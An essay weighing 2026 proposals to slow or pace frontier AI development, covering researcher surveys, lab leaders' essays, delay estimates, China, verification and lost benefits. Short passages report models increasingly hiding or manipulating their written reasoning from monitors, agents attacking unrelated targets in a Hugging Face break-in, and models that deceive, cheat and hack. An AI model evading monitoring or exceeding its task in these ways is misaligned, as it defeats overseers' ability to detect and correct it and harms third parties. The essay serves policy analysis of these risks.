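The result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field. The team invited 182 researchers, some because they had published on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and others because an earlier interviewee had suggested them. People who have written papers about self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than people who work on medical imaging. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 61% to 91%.

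Laboratory and academic researchers differed most over how hard the remaining steps to automated research would be. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as telling a groundbreaking idea from a mediocre one before testing it.

Laboratory researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Laboratory staff have seen several years of rapid progress firsthand, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory, and companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate the pace of progress.

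The interviewers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, but not about whether development should slow down. Opinions on red lines were split. Several sceptics preferred compulsory reports on how far each company had automated its research. Such reports could matter a great deal, because half of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, where outsiders could not see them.

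### The calls of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but it did not ask anyone to do so yet. It promised to research how developers could check on one another, because a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Staff from several laboratories published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement on 28 July. They asked for US support in developing tools to pace AI, not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz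 quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine.

Pachocki (2026) asked for more in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He also wanted those standards to become compulsory, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

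Part of Pachocki's concern was that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI checks this text for signs that a model is pursuing something it shouldn't. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning during training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. If this continues and nothing replaces the method, developers will know less about each new model as models become more capable.

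Pachocki's company was still moving fast. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. On the day of the essay, the company reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing on recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this did not make faster research the right choice for researchers collectively.

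Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry. *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay* (Parekh, 2026) says Coxon feared that laboratories were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control, and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A resignation doesn't specify a policy, but it is a much greater sacrifice than adding a signature, so it is stronger evidence that the person means it.

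Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following weekend. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wanted governments to help with this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

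Amodei gave two reasons for the timing. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

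He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and hack, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask how the extra time would be used. It also implies that the best time to slow down is when researchers can learn about these dangers from models that aren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

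### How much a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the same essay he rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

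The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during the six weeks, so the later training run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

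A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a more drastic measure, a limit on the share of their computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
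| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| Cap computing for capabilities research at 15%, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

All these figures come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and they are very uncertain. The group also assumes that AI will soon do most AI research, so someone who expects human researchers to remain essential would calculate the delays differently. The figures measure only time, so if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, the table would not show the benefit.

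Still, the estimates show why a survey answer in favour of "slowing" can mean little, since a specialist who says yes could have either two days or two years in mind.

The announcement also left Anthropic free to decide when to slow down and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised this problem in September after earlier temporary slowdowns, including a two-week training pause at OpenAI. He called them a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He also wanted companies to use the time to add serious safeguards, which he thought were still missing.

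### Competition with China

Opponents of an American slowdown have long argued that China would use the time to catch up. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which the United States fails to close loopholes in its controls on computing power. In that scenario, Chinese companies reach the frontier and may overtake American ones, and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression.

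Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and can steal American models and methods. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy or steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but an American slowdown would not hold back a company that reached the frontier through its own research.

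According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replied that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. One of these is to restrict exports of advanced chips.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

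Amodei and Lifland thus disagree about China largely because they disagree about how long safety research will take. The American lead might cover much of that time if the research takes a year or two, but no plausible lead would if it takes ten years.

An agreement between the United States and China may not be hopeless. Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would do far less than a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but it would give the two governments some practice in exchanging information they would rather keep to themselves.

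### Verification and surveillance

Countries that agree to slow down need to know that the others are slowing down too. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other purposes. The incentive to cheat is also enormous, since whoever continues in secret could take the lead. One laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that checking compliance with limits on self-improvement would be "a nightmare".

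The evaluators that Amodei proposed could see which models a company was training and whether it was keeping its promises if the company let them in, but they could not find a secret project in another country. Anthropic pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. It also noted that such verification systems took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long.

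Larsen and Dean suggest starting with computing power. Companies would regularly disclose how much they use to serve customers, do safety work and make models more capable, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Computing power is easier to audit than "pace", which has no agreed unit. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that might not follow.

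A precise limit can also fail to slow development. If a company finds a method that needs half as much computing, it can stay under the cap and still go twice as fast. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is supposed to prevent. Regulators would have to adjust the cap as methods improved, and companies would have a reason to keep those improvements secret.

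Verification can also be too intrusive. Max Hodak raised the prospect of a surveillance state when Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November, and some researchers in the 2025 interviews had similar fears about enforcing red lines.

The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends on what it covers. Frontier training currently takes huge numbers of chips, so inspectors could focus on a few companies and their data centres and leave ordinary programmers alone. That is intrusive for the companies, but many banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors. Hodak's objection becomes stronger over time, because better methods may eventually let a small group train a dangerous model on ordinary equipment, and a permanent ban would then require governments to watch far more people. This is much less of a problem for a slowdown of a year or two.

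### Lost benefits

Slower AI progress could lead to more deaths by delaying medical cures. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI does bring cures that quickly, even a one-year delay would mean they arrive too late for many patients.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI systems. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

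One reply is that slowing research on more capable models needn't slow the use of existing ones. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for customers. After the shift they propose, capabilities research gets 19% and customers get 51%. A hospital that uses the company's current model might get faster or cheaper service, but it would wait longer for a better model, which some cures may require.

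Progress in AI also doesn't immediately turn into cures. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use. If clinical trials take most of the time between an idea and a treatment, changes that don't involve frontier models, such as running more trials in parallel, may bring treatments to patients sooner. But a delay at the start still pushes back every later step, unless trials were already the bottleneck.

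So the benefits are a good reason to keep a slowdown as short and narrow as possible. Whether they outweigh the risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a slowdown would reduce that likelihood, and experts disagree widely on both.

### The interests of market leaders

Companies that ask for a slowdown may hope to protect their position. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic's rivals would find it harder to catch up.

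Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection by calling for laws that would also bind Anthropic and let the government block dangerous models. Some critics object instead to government regulation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

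Self-interest doesn't explain every call for a slowdown. Coxon gave up his job, and Pachocki works for a company that, in Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating. Laboratory staff who own shares might lose money if progress slowed. Investors did not seem worried by Anthropic's own measures, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, according to Parekh. They may have thought the delay too small to matter.

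Slowing only the leader would remove the suspicion, but it would let less cautious rivals catch up, which Anthropic fears. A better test of a proposal is whether an independent body sets the limits and can tighten them even if the leading company objects.

### Doubt that self-improvement is near

Much of the case for acting now depends on AI soon being able to improve itself with little human help. OpenAI's September figures partly support those who doubt this. Fortune (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

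Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is also mixed. The company deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

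Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also expected thinking of good experiments to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. But only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Anthropic replies that brilliant ideas are rare even among people, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work and people only choose the direction, research still speeds up. Pachocki goes further. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check those results, so it's hard to know how much weight to give his prediction.

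The outside world might also limit the speed of AI progress. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses the example of self-driving cars, which have to encounter failures on real roads before they can learn from them. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in many jobs. It applies less to AI research, since an agent can run an experiment on a computer and get the result within hours.

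Doubts about self-improvement count more against some proposals than others. If self-improvement is decades away, a disruptive slowdown today would gain little. But the tools that laboratory staff asked for in July would be much less disruptive, and would be useful if the doubters turned out to be wrong. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of fast self-improvement soon could reasonably oppose a slowdown and support the statement.

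### Why signatures are not percentages

*Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatures, far more than the survey's 103 answers, but unlike the survey, it doesn't record how many people disagree. An employee who hasn't signed may disagree, may not have seen the statement, or may agree and prefer not to say so in public.

The number of people who could have signed is also unclear. The 1,386 signatures would be about 14% of eligible employees if the companies had 10,000 between them and under 5% if they had 30,000, though neither figure would be the share who agreed.

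The number of signatories also depends on the date of the count. A Bloomberg headline in The AI Daily Brief gave more than 1,100, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 the day after publication. The later rise to 1,386 doesn't show that opinion had shifted, because the statement had more time to reach people.

Employers can also influence who signs. When a chief executive signs, some employees may feel safer signing and others may feel they should. Staff who agree may be more reluctant to sign if their company's leaders stay silent.

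People who want different things can sign the same broadly worded statement. Amodei signed in July and later rejected a pause, while Coxon, who also appears to have signed, left the industry because he feared it was close to losing control. Counting both as supporters of "a slowdown" would hide most of their disagreement.

Companies can also support statements that have competing aims. The AI Daily Brief notes that, days before the staff statement, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined that letter after a short delay and then endorsed the staff statement. The two positions are compatible, but the pace of freely available models is harder to control because their developers cannot recall them.

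Essays and resignations are even less useful for estimating how many researchers hold a view. Journalists report on Pachocki and Amodei because of their positions, and on Coxon because leaving is unusual. They did not report on the thousands of researchers who read the same essays and went back to work. Those researchers may have stayed silent because they firmly disagreed, because they needed the salary, or for some other reason.
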